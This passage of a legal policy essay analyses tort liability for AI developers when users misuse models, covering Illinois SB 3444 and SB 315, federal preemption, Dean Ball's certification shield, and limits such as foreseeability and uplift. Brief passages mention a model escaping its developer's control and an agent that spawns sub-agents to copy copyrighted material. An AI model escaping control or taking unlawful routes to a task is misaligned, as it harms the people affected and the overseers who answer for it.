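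Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless would keep its protection. Suppose a developer publishes both documents and tests whether its model can help people attack industrial equipment. An employee misreads the results, and the developer leaves out a filter that costs $3 million a year. The filter would have cut the yearly chance of a $600 million disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $6 million a year, so omitting it was negligent under the Hand formula. Attackers then use the model to release chlorine from a water plant and kill 120 people, causing losses of $5 million per death.

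In a negligence case, a jury that found the developer 20 percent at fault would make it pay $120 million. Under SB 3444, the developer would pay nothing, because misreading a test is careless but not reckless. If the attack had killed 90 people and injured nobody else, the shield would not apply, and the developer would owe $90 million. Dobbs could still sue over her leg.

The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill does almost the opposite of SB 3444, since it makes developers liable without fault once at least 100 people die. A developer with limited assets already has too little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe it could never pay for, and the shield in SB 3444 would remove most of that reason. This counts against defending SB 3444's threshold on the ground that only the largest claims could bankrupt a developer.

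Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that SB 3444 sets the bar "very low", because liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend on a company's state of mind. American courts have not yet put AI development in that category, but the bar is also low compared with ordinary negligence. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible", because it would give developers near-total protection from claims over extreme events in return for very little. Munis adds that the bill provides no way to enforce the safety plans it calls for.

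The recklessness condition could also discourage testing. A developer that releases a model after its tests clearly showed the danger might be reckless, while one that tested superficially could more easily claim an honest mistake.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Illinois bills

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Its spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill would not protect OpenAI from the suits over the attacks at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, because neither came close to the bill's threshold.

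Anthropic announced its opposition to the bill in April 2026. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct, but the bill would have shielded the careless developer in the chlorine example.

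Anthropic instead supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and would create a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. SB 3444 has no provisions on children.

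SB 3444 was still in committee at the end of March, with a deadline of 24 April, and experts told Fortune in April that it was unlikely to pass. In July Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which made Illinois the third state with a safety law for large AI developers, after California and New York. Illinois was also the first state to require a yearly independent third-party audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

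SB 315 applies before anyone is hurt. Developers must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, including a model helping with weapons, carrying out attacks autonomously, or escaping its developer's control. But according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors check only whether a company follows its own standards. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as New York's. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028.

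### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework that asks Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome. Under the framework, states could not regulate AI development or penalise developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. These recommendations have no legal effect unless Congress adopts them.

States could still decide where data centres may go, set rules for AI in public services, and enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* predicts that ordinary negligence and product liability law will also remain in force, unless states amend it to single out AI.

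It is therefore unclear whether Dobbs could still sue. Negligence is a general law, but the developer would argue that damages penalise it for Pruitt's crime. Dobbs would reply that she is suing over the developer's own decision to leave out the filter. Just Security warns that the clause on other people's conduct would override the long-standing state-law principle that makers are accountable for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating whether the clause covers a developer's own carelessness.

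In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026), Gabrielle Tran asks when a requirement to design a product safely becomes liability for what somebody else does with it. She gives California's SB 243 as an example of a clear design requirement. It makes companies that offer companion chatbots adopt procedures for preventing crises, and a company without them has broken the law whatever its users do. Broader duties, such as monitoring use continually or adapting safeguards as users change their behaviour, are more open to challenge because a developer can argue that the state is punishing it for its users' conduct.

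One way to tell a design requirement from liability for other people's conduct is to ask whether a developer could break the rule even if nobody misused its model. A developer could break a rule requiring a filter for hacking code as soon as it released a model without one, so that rule is a design requirement. A rule that made developers repay every victim of AI-assisted fraud would be liability for other people's conduct. A state rule requiring developers to update a filter within 30 days of learning about a new way around it would be harder to classify. The duty would begin only after someone had attacked the filter, but the developer would break the rule through its own delay.

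Tran expects that a federal ban on liability for third parties' conduct would lead states to write narrow requirements that are easier to defend. She thinks this could make state laws clearer or limit how much they achieve. The second effect is the greater concern for deliberate misuse, because a law that requires a filter but not regular updates may soon protect very few people.

The framework would also give developers a defence without a ruling on Section 230, the law that protects online platforms. Tran wrote that, as of April 2026, the law had never been material to a case about AI-generated text. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. OpenAI won on ordinary defamation grounds without invoking Section 230. Tran suggests that companies avoid testing the law because a court might decide that a chatbot's output is not speech, and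 they would then lose First Amendment protection as well.

Members of Congress have proposed both narrower and broader liability since the framework appeared. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

### Protection in return for certification

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at Fathom, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a government commission should license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over its customers' misuse, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for other harm, such as fraud by a model that escaped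 during the company's own tests.

Ball wants several private bodies to compete, because he thinks they would adopt new methods faster than a government agency and could specialise, for example in open-weight models. Developers might, however, choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and all the developers it had certified would lose their protection at once.

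Suppose a lenient body saves each client $20 million a year in testing, and losing protection would expose each client to $300 million in claims. If the commission has a 5 percent chance of revoking the body's licence each year, each client's expected loss is $15 million a year, so developers will prefer that body. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $30 million, and they will choose another. The threat of revocation therefore works only if the commission is willing to carry it out. It may hesitate if one body has certified most of the industry, because revoking the licence would expose careful developers to claims as well as careless ones.

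Under Ball's plan, Dobbs would have to show that releasing the model without the filter was grossly negligent or reckless. She might succeed, because the developer's testers had found the weakness and the filter was cheap and ready. The victims in the chlorine example would probably fail, because the developer in that case had made an honest mistake.

The table compares the shields for a developer that has been certified under Ball's plan, has published the documents SB 3444 requires, and has not knowingly broken any relevant statute. "Careless" means negligent but not grossly negligent.

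| Rule | Careless, Dobbs hurt | Careless, 120 killed | Reckless, 120 killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence without a shield | Damages | Damages | Damages |
| Shield modelled on the gun law | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| SB 3444 | Damages | Nothing | Damages |
| Ball's full protection | Nothing | Nothing | Damages |

Ball would also accept weaker versions. In one, protection could end above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, which would leave developers liable for the disasters that SB 3444 would excuse. In another, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

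### The case for shields

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. If a fraudster uses a telephone to rob thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the telephone company. Ball argues that people can misuse such basic technologies in so many ways that regulation deals with the harm better than lawsuits do. Since people use intelligence for everything, he also doubts that any misuse of an AI model would count as unforeseeable. He imagines someone who discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence and sells the water, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the apes do with that intelligence.

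Full liability would hold the seller responsible, but negligence law would make the seller pay only for leaving out a reasonable precaution. The comparison with telephones is also weaker for a chatbot that supplies the harmful material itself. A telephone company carries the fraudster's words, whereas the chatbot wrote Pruitt's code, and its developer could have made it refuse.

Lawsuits take years and AI changes within months, so juries may judge a developer's old decisions by newer standards. A developer that left out classifiers in early 2025, when they were expensive to run, might face a jury in 2029 that knows them as a cheap, standard precaution. Ball worries that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards for frontier AI, based on whichever cases came first. Developers would also get few rulings to guide them, because most cases settle or fail before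 trial.

Courts can reduce this problem by telling jurors to consider only what the developer knew and could have done at the time. Ball's presumption of reasonable care would also help, because jurors would start from a standard that experts had approved before the injury. Unlike full immunity, the presumption would still let a victim win by showing that the developer was careless.

Ball also criticises lawsuits as a way to compensate people. Only about half of the money from American tort cases reaches victims, and the rest goes on lawyers and other costs. A federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines, mostly without lawsuits, delivers about 85 percent of its money to victims. But Ball's proposal does not include a compensation fund, so victims of ordinary carelessness who could not recover from the wrongdoer would get nothing.

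The White House argues for a single national standard because state AI rules conflict. A developer releases one model for the whole country, so it may have to follow the strictest rule everywhere or maintain different versions. Just Security counts nearly 100 AI measures in 38 states. Frontier safety laws conflict less than one might expect from that count, because New York and Illinois largely copied California's approach.

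Congress could also replace the state rules with a federal duty of care, an option the Senate negotiators have considered. The White House framework would replace them with much less. According to Just Security, the only obligations it would impose on developers are to protect children, and it would not require safety tests before frontier models are released.

Just Security also accuses the industry of contradicting itself. Companies respond to proposed state AI laws by saying that existing law is enough, but when victims sue under existing law, the companies argue that it doesn't fit AI, for instance because a chatbot is a service and not a product. A lawyer can reasonably make the second argument for a client, but it weakens the case for relying on general laws alone.

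**Delayed or cancelled releases.** Ball thinks that any liability for misuse would in practice become strict liability for open-weight models, because a developer could always have had stronger safeguards by keeping its model private. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. In 2025 a Chinese start-up released Manus, an AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Its lack of safeguards raised concerns. If someone had used Manus to cause harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest company for an American to sue, however small its part in the harm. Ball adds that one bad ruling could delay American developers by months while they compete with China.

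A legislature can address most of these problems without granting immunity. It could require juries to count the public benefits of open release when they decide whether publishing a model was reasonable. It could also limit each defendant to its own share of the damages, so Anthropic would pay 5 percent of a loss if it was 5 percent at fault. The victim might then recover less, because another defendant, such as a start-up, might be unable to pay its share.

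The history of liability insurance gives Ball better evidence. In the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to afford insurance or could not get it, partly because nobody could predict what courts would award. States have since made liability more predictable by capping some damages and requiring stronger scientific evidence, which suggests that reform can work without a liability shield.

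The gun law provides some evidence of how immunity affects supply. Mark Gius found in a 2024 study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that the law increased the production and sale of handguns but had little effect on rifles and shotguns. A shield might similarly lead developers to release more models. The benefit to the public would depend on how much good and harm those additional models do, and a shielded developer has less reason to consider the harm.

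Ball argues that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the cost of misuse. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day, while investigators pursue each case and the developer has little obligation to prevent the next one. He calls it unjust to leave that whole burden to the government and taxpayers.

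## Where a developer's responsibility should stop

The cases differ widely on where a maker's responsibility stops. In the table, the burden of a precaution includes what honest users lose as well as what the maker spends.

| Case | Who did the harm | Precaution | Burden | Who was held to what | Where the line fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash protection | Often a careless driver | Safer steering, roofs and airbags | A design change to each car | Maker pays for the added injury, usually shared with the driver | Maker answers for the design, not the crash |
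| Very fast cars | A reckless driver | A lower top speed | Less power for overtaking | Maker owed nothing | No duty to control the driver |
| Stolen Kias and Hyundais | Thieves | Immobilisers | Almost none for honest drivers | Makers settled | No verdict, but some judges accepted a duty |
| Shootings and ChatGPT | Users | Human review, a call to the police | Less privacy, reports about harmless people | Nobody yet | Undecided |
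| Weapons and hacking safeguards | Users | Classifiers, identity checks | Few lost answers on weapons, many on security | Developers, mostly to their own policies | Varies by subject and by user |
| California and New York laws | Users or models | A published safety framework | Testing and paperwork | Large developers, to their own promises | No general duty to act reasonably |
| European Union law | Users or models | Safeguards people can expect | Heaviest for small companies | Developers, to fines and to damages for defects | No damages without a defect |
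| Strict liability bill | Users or models | Any, including delay | Irrelevant | Developers would pay in full | Catastrophes only |
| Gun makers' immunity | Criminals | Guns that only the owner can fire | Irrelevant | Makers owe nothing in most cases | A few exceptions, such as knowing violations |

The burden on honest users explains the different results better than the wrongdoer's identity does, since makers are sometimes responsible for harm done by somebody else and sometimes not. Judges more readily accepted claims about crash protection and immobilisers, which careful drivers barely notice, than a claim that would have slowed everyone's car. Lawyers, scholars and developers have also suggested several more general limits.

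### Harm that nobody could foresee

A developer cannot guard against a danger it cannot anticipate. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes thought an act excusable if the person "neither did nor could, with due care, have foreseen any harm".

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) asks how this limit should apply to AI agents that injure people while working with little or no human oversight. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The family will describe the harm broadly, as a dangerous mistake by an agent, while the developer will describe it narrowly, as an odd interaction between the agent's planning and this hospital's data. In states such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts before deciding whether any duty exists, a judge who accepts the narrow description could end the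 case before a jury hears it.

Abungu would have judges treat personal injury as a foreseeable category of harm whenever it results from the misuse, misalignment (acting against human intentions) or malfunction of the developer's agent. A jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the particular injury was too remote. Abungu's reason is that developers chose to build unpredictable systems. They could have built simpler ones that people can inspect, but they preferred complex ones that perform better and find their own ways to reach a goal.

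That reasoning is weaker for frontier models than for a hospital scheduler. Nobody knows how to build a simple, transparent system that can write software and discuss medicine, so the alternative may be to build no such model. The argument is then closer to Gabriel Weil's point about activity levels than to a complaint that the developer skipped a precaution. For misuse, however, Abungu's category hardly depends on this argument, because every developer knows that some users will try to hurt people.

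Courts also rarely require a defendant to have foreseen the details. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) describes a case against a contractor that had allegedly failed to secure a construction site. A driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into the site, knocking a man into a container of boiling liquid. The court let a jury decide whether the contractor should have foreseen such an accident.

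Foreseeability is a weak limit on responsibility because it excludes so little. A car dealer can foresee that some customers will drive irresponsibly, yet courts have ruled that dealers need not check whether customers have a driving licence, according to a passage of the *Restatement (Third)* that Ramakrishnan quotes. Almost any misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable in that loose sense. Unforeseeability should therefore excuse a developer only when nobody in its position could have expected that kind of harm, and most disputes will have to be decided on other grounds.

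### When the user commits a crime

Many people feel that a criminal, and not someone who was only careless, should answer for a crime. In *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, the law professor David Robertson attributes this reaction to the "man in the street" and says it underlies two common defences: that the defendant had no duty to protect the victim, and that the crime was a superseding cause.

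Goldberg and Zipursky show how far liability could extend without such a limit. A man who co-signs a car loan for a friend prone to road rage might owe damages to anyone the friend hits with the car. A fertiliser maker that knows terrorists can turn its product into a bomb might owe damages to every victim of such a bombing. In 1999 a federal appeals court dismissed such a claim against a fertiliser maker.

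Under some older decisions, a careless party was not liable if someone else then caused the harm on purpose. In one that Kowert describes, a railway company carelessly let a tank car derail and spill petrol into a street, where it exploded. The company could be liable if a man had set off the petrol by accident while lighting a cigar, but not if he had lit it on purpose.

This distinction makes no sense when a precaution's whole purpose is to stop crime. The filter in Dobbs's case existed to stop people like Pruitt. If his crime excused the developer, the developer could never be liable for leaving the filter out. Judge Richard Posner similarly argued that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot avoid liability by blaming the tiger for the mauling.

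In *Johnston v. Harris*, the Michigan Supreme Court quoted the Second Restatement's rule to the same effect, which applies to a third person's act "whether innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious, or criminal".

The rule applies only to a defendant who was careless, so the man who co-signed the loan should win. The fertiliser maker, like the maker of kitchen knives, should also win unless it ignored an affordable way to make its product harder to turn into a bomb. Such defendants may still have to pay to defend a lawsuit first, but judges can reduce that expense by ruling out whole categories of weak claims early, as they did for car dealers. Ramakrishnan thinks they may need to do so often in AI cases.

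A developer can more fairly object to paying a user's share of the damages. In a state where one defendant must cover what another cannot pay, a developer that was only 20 percent at fault could end up paying nearly all of Dobbs's damages. That is a reason to cap the developer's share. The user's crime should reduce what a careless developer pays, but it should not end the developer's duty.

### Help that is available elsewhere

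If a search engine would have given Pruitt the same code just as quickly, refusing him would have protected nobody, and the same refusal would have inconvenienced every gate installer who asked. This argument for limiting the duty to cases of uplift is strong for isolated facts, such as how a common lock works.

But a model can increase the scale of a crime without teaching the criminal anything. Ramakrishnan imagines one that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to far more computers. Ramakrishnan is surely right that releasing a good email tool should not by itself make the developer liable. Still, a developer that sees one account sending a million infected messages and does nothing has been careless, even though the criminal could have sent any one of those messages by hand.

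A developer may also learn things about a user that a book's publisher could not. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a person dies by suicide after getting relevant information from a chatbot. The developer had not installed readily available monitoring, which would have detected strong signs of distress. The same information may well have been in a library, but the complaint is that the developer missed those signs.

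The comparison can also be circular. Suppose five developers all leave out the same cheap filter. Each can argue that Pruitt would have got the code from one of the other four, so Dobbs loses her case against all of them, even though she would have been safe if all five had used the filter. To avoid this, a court could ignore any alternative that was available only because another developer had skipped the same reasonable precaution. That would change the usual test of cause in fact, which depends on what would actually have happened.

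With that change, uplift is probably the most useful limit, because it protects millions of ordinary answers and focuses a developer's effort on the help that people cannot easily get elsewhere.

### Control and the supply chain

Once a developer has handed its model to another company, the developer may have no way to filter the model's answers or suspend a user. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that trains a copy of a model further to diagnose rare diseases. The university is careless in the training, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had some reason to expect the university to be careless.

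He compares this with the rule for component parts. Courts have been reluctant to impose strict liability on the maker of a sound part when another company builds it into a defective product. One reason is that the part's maker could hardly insure against the risks of every product that might contain it. A general-purpose model can go into even more products than a valve or a switch.

However, a developer may lack control because of its own choices. It may have published the model's weights, or protected them so badly that somebody stole them. If a thief sold Pruitt a copy, the developer could not have filtered his request, but it could have secured the weights. Ramakrishnan counts poor security among the ways developers can enable misuse.

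It is therefore better to ask which decisions each company controlled than who controlled the model at the end. *Operational Agency* proposes that courts draw a diagram of how the decisions of developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users combined to cause a harm, and divide the blame accordingly. Courts would also use the AI system's features as evidence about the people behind it. Weak safeguards, for example, would suggest that somebody had taken too little care.

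Suppose a security firm fine-tunes a model for gate installers and sells access to it, and Pruitt uses it to attack Dobbs. The table shows who, besides Pruitt, should be accountable to Dobbs.

| What went wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, as the developer's tests had predicted, but the developer warned nobody | The developer |
| The developer gave a clear warning, and the firm ignored it | The firm |
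| The firm sold Pruitt an account without checking that he was an installer | The firm |
| The developer knew that the firm often sold accounts to criminals, and kept supplying it | Both |

Abungu would also let a jury consider whether someone had fine-tuned a model so heavily that its original developer should no longer be responsible. Ending the developer's responsibility makes sense for a danger the fine-tuning created, but not for a weakness the original model already had.

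A developer should be excused from precautions it no longer has the control to take. It should still be responsible for giving up that control carelessly, or for failing to tell a customer about a weakness that the developer knew of and the customer did not.

### Someone better placed to prevent the harm

John Wentworth's principle is to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That may be someone other than the developer, such as a bank that can delay a suspicious transfer, a company that makes DNA to order and can check each order for dangerous sequences, or a firm that deploys a model in a clinic and knows who its users are.

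Whether another party's ability to prevent a harm should relieve the developer depends on what that party actually does. Suppose that scams written with a model would cost victims $10 million a year, and that a $1.5 million filter would halve whatever losses banks don't prevent. If banks stop 80 percent of the losses by delaying suspicious transfers, $2 million remains and the filter would save $1 million, so the developer can reasonably leave it out. If the banks do nothing, the filter would save $5 million, and the developer should add it.

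For the most serious harms, it is unwise to rely on one safeguard, even a good one. Suppose DNA companies miss one dangerous order in 20, and a developer's classifier misses one dangerous request in 20. If the two fail independently, an attacker gets past both only once in 400 attempts. The second safeguard matters a great deal when an attack could kill thousands of people. An attacker can also look for a DNA company that doesn't check its orders.

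If another party is better placed to prevent a harm, the developer should be allowed to do less only when that party is actually taking the precaution and the remaining harm is small enough to tolerate. The developer cannot defend itself by pointing to, for example, a bank that could have acted but didn't.

### Three requests

A user asks a chatbot what happens when bleach mixes with ammonia. The chatbot answers that the mixture gives off toxic gas and that anyone who has made it should get into fresh air. The user later gasses a flatmate. The developer had no duty to refuse the question, even though it controlled the chatbot, could foresee that somebody would abuse such an answer, and is not excused by the user's crime in itself. Many bottles of bleach carry the same warning, so the answer added almost nothing to the user's ability to cause harm, and it protects people who are cleaning a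 bathroom.

But if the user first writes that he wants to hurt his flatmate, the chatbot should refuse to help, for the same reason that nobody should hand car keys to a man who is plainly drunk. This holds even though the fact is on the bottle.

A user asks for a letter in which a grandson says he has lost his wallet abroad and needs $2,000. A novelist, a bank training its staff, or a fraudster might want this. A fraudster could write much the same letter himself. If he sent 20 a day by hand and one in 500 succeeded, he would steal an average of $80 a day. If an AI agent sent 10,000 a day with the same success rate, he would steal an average of $40,000 a day.

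A developer should refuse openly fraudulent requests and watch for accounts that produce letters about lost wallets in bulk, but it need not refuse every such letter. The developer has less to do when banks do more to stop fraudulent payments.

A victim might still have no negligence claim, because the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to cases where a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer, such as a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Here the fraudster is the user, so even that reform might not help. A regulator would be better placed than the victim to enforce the developer's duty.

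**A task in harmless parts.** Over three weeks, a user planning a burglary asks an AI agent to list a warehouse's delivery times, hire someone to photograph its loading bay, ask its security company about holiday hours, and rent a van. A film crew might make the same requests. The user later injures a guard during the burglary.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, warns that AI agents can already hire people through online platforms, including one set up for agents to do this, and that those people may not know they are helping with a crime. The photographer in this example would probably have no criminal intent. When many people and systems are involved, each may appear to have done nothing wrong. Krook would hold users and hired workers responsible, in some cases without proof of intent, and would make developers subject to strict liability offences for public harm and systemic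 risks.

Each step alone gives the burglar little uplift. The agent helps him by planning and coordinating the steps, so checking each request on its own would miss the danger. A developer that hosts the agent can review the whole task, as Vandana Joshi argues OpenAI should have done with the Florida gunman's messages. But most people who photograph a building and rent a van are honest, so blocking every such combination would do more harm than good. The developer might reasonably ask the user to explain the purpose, or send the most worrying combinations to a human reviewer.

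The burglar could also divide the work among three companies' agents. Then no developer would see enough to be suspicious, and the duty should stop there. Reasonable care does not require a company to search its rivals' records, and a system that let companies pool their users' conversations would seriously threaten privacy.

Sometimes the agent, rather than the user, divides the task. In an example from *Operational Agency*, a user makes a lawful request for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several smaller agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material to produce it. The developer has a weaker excuse here than in the burglary, because its own product chose the unlawful method and nobody was trying to deceive it.

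### Lost jobs and weaker learning

A duty of care is a poor fit for some real harms, even though they could affect far more people than violent misuse does. For example, a translator may lose clients to chatbots, or a student may learn less by having a chatbot write essays.

One view is that income lost to AI is a matter for public policy. When a translator's clients replace her with an AI model, they have not misused it, and the law does not generally treat competition as a wrong. If she loses $50,000 a year and her clients save $60,000, a court that counted her loss as harm would also have to count their savings as a benefit. The developer could have protected her only by making the model worse at translation. She would also struggle to prove which of several developers' models replaced her. Elected governments can tax the gains, pay for retraining or support people who lose their income,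 and they can make those choices for everyone at once.

Ramakrishnan takes a similar position on compensation. He thinks there is a case for a public scheme if AI causes widespread unemployment, but that a legislature should probably make it part of broader economic reforms. Making people prove a claim against a developer first would be slow and expensive, and he sees no obvious reason to limit such a scheme to injuries caused by AI.

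Learning is slightly different because a developer can affect it through design, for example by having a chatbot prompt students to try a problem before it explains the answer. But a finished essay may harm a student who needed the practice and help an adult who only needed the text. Teachers and parents usually know whether a student needs the practice, and schools can decide when students may use AI.

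The other view is that developers owe the public at least monitoring and disclosure. Developers have records of what people use their models for, and governments and schools do not. Every few months, a developer could publish which occupations' tasks its customers are handing over to AI and how often students ask for finished work instead of an explanation. This would cost little compared with training a model. It would not require anyone to decide whether the developer was to blame, and it would give governments earlier warning of a problem they may have to deal with.

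Such figures would show how people use a model, but not whether a worker found another job or a student failed an exam. Developers could also choose measures that flatter them, and they might stop studying a question if the answers could embarrass them. A legislature could reduce these problems by specifying what developers must report and by giving independent researchers access to data that does not identify users.

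The second view is more persuasive as a proposal for legislation than as an account of what developers already owe under tort law. Judges would have no good way to decide which social changes a company should track, but a legislature can write a short list and revise it.

A developer can still owe something to particular people when it makes a specific promise. Suppose a company sells schools an AI tutor and advertises that it improves results. The company's own trial then finds that students who use the tutor do worse in exams, but the company keeps running the advertisement. The schools have been misled about a product they paid for. Ordinary consumer and contract law can deal with that without a new duty to protect education as a whole.
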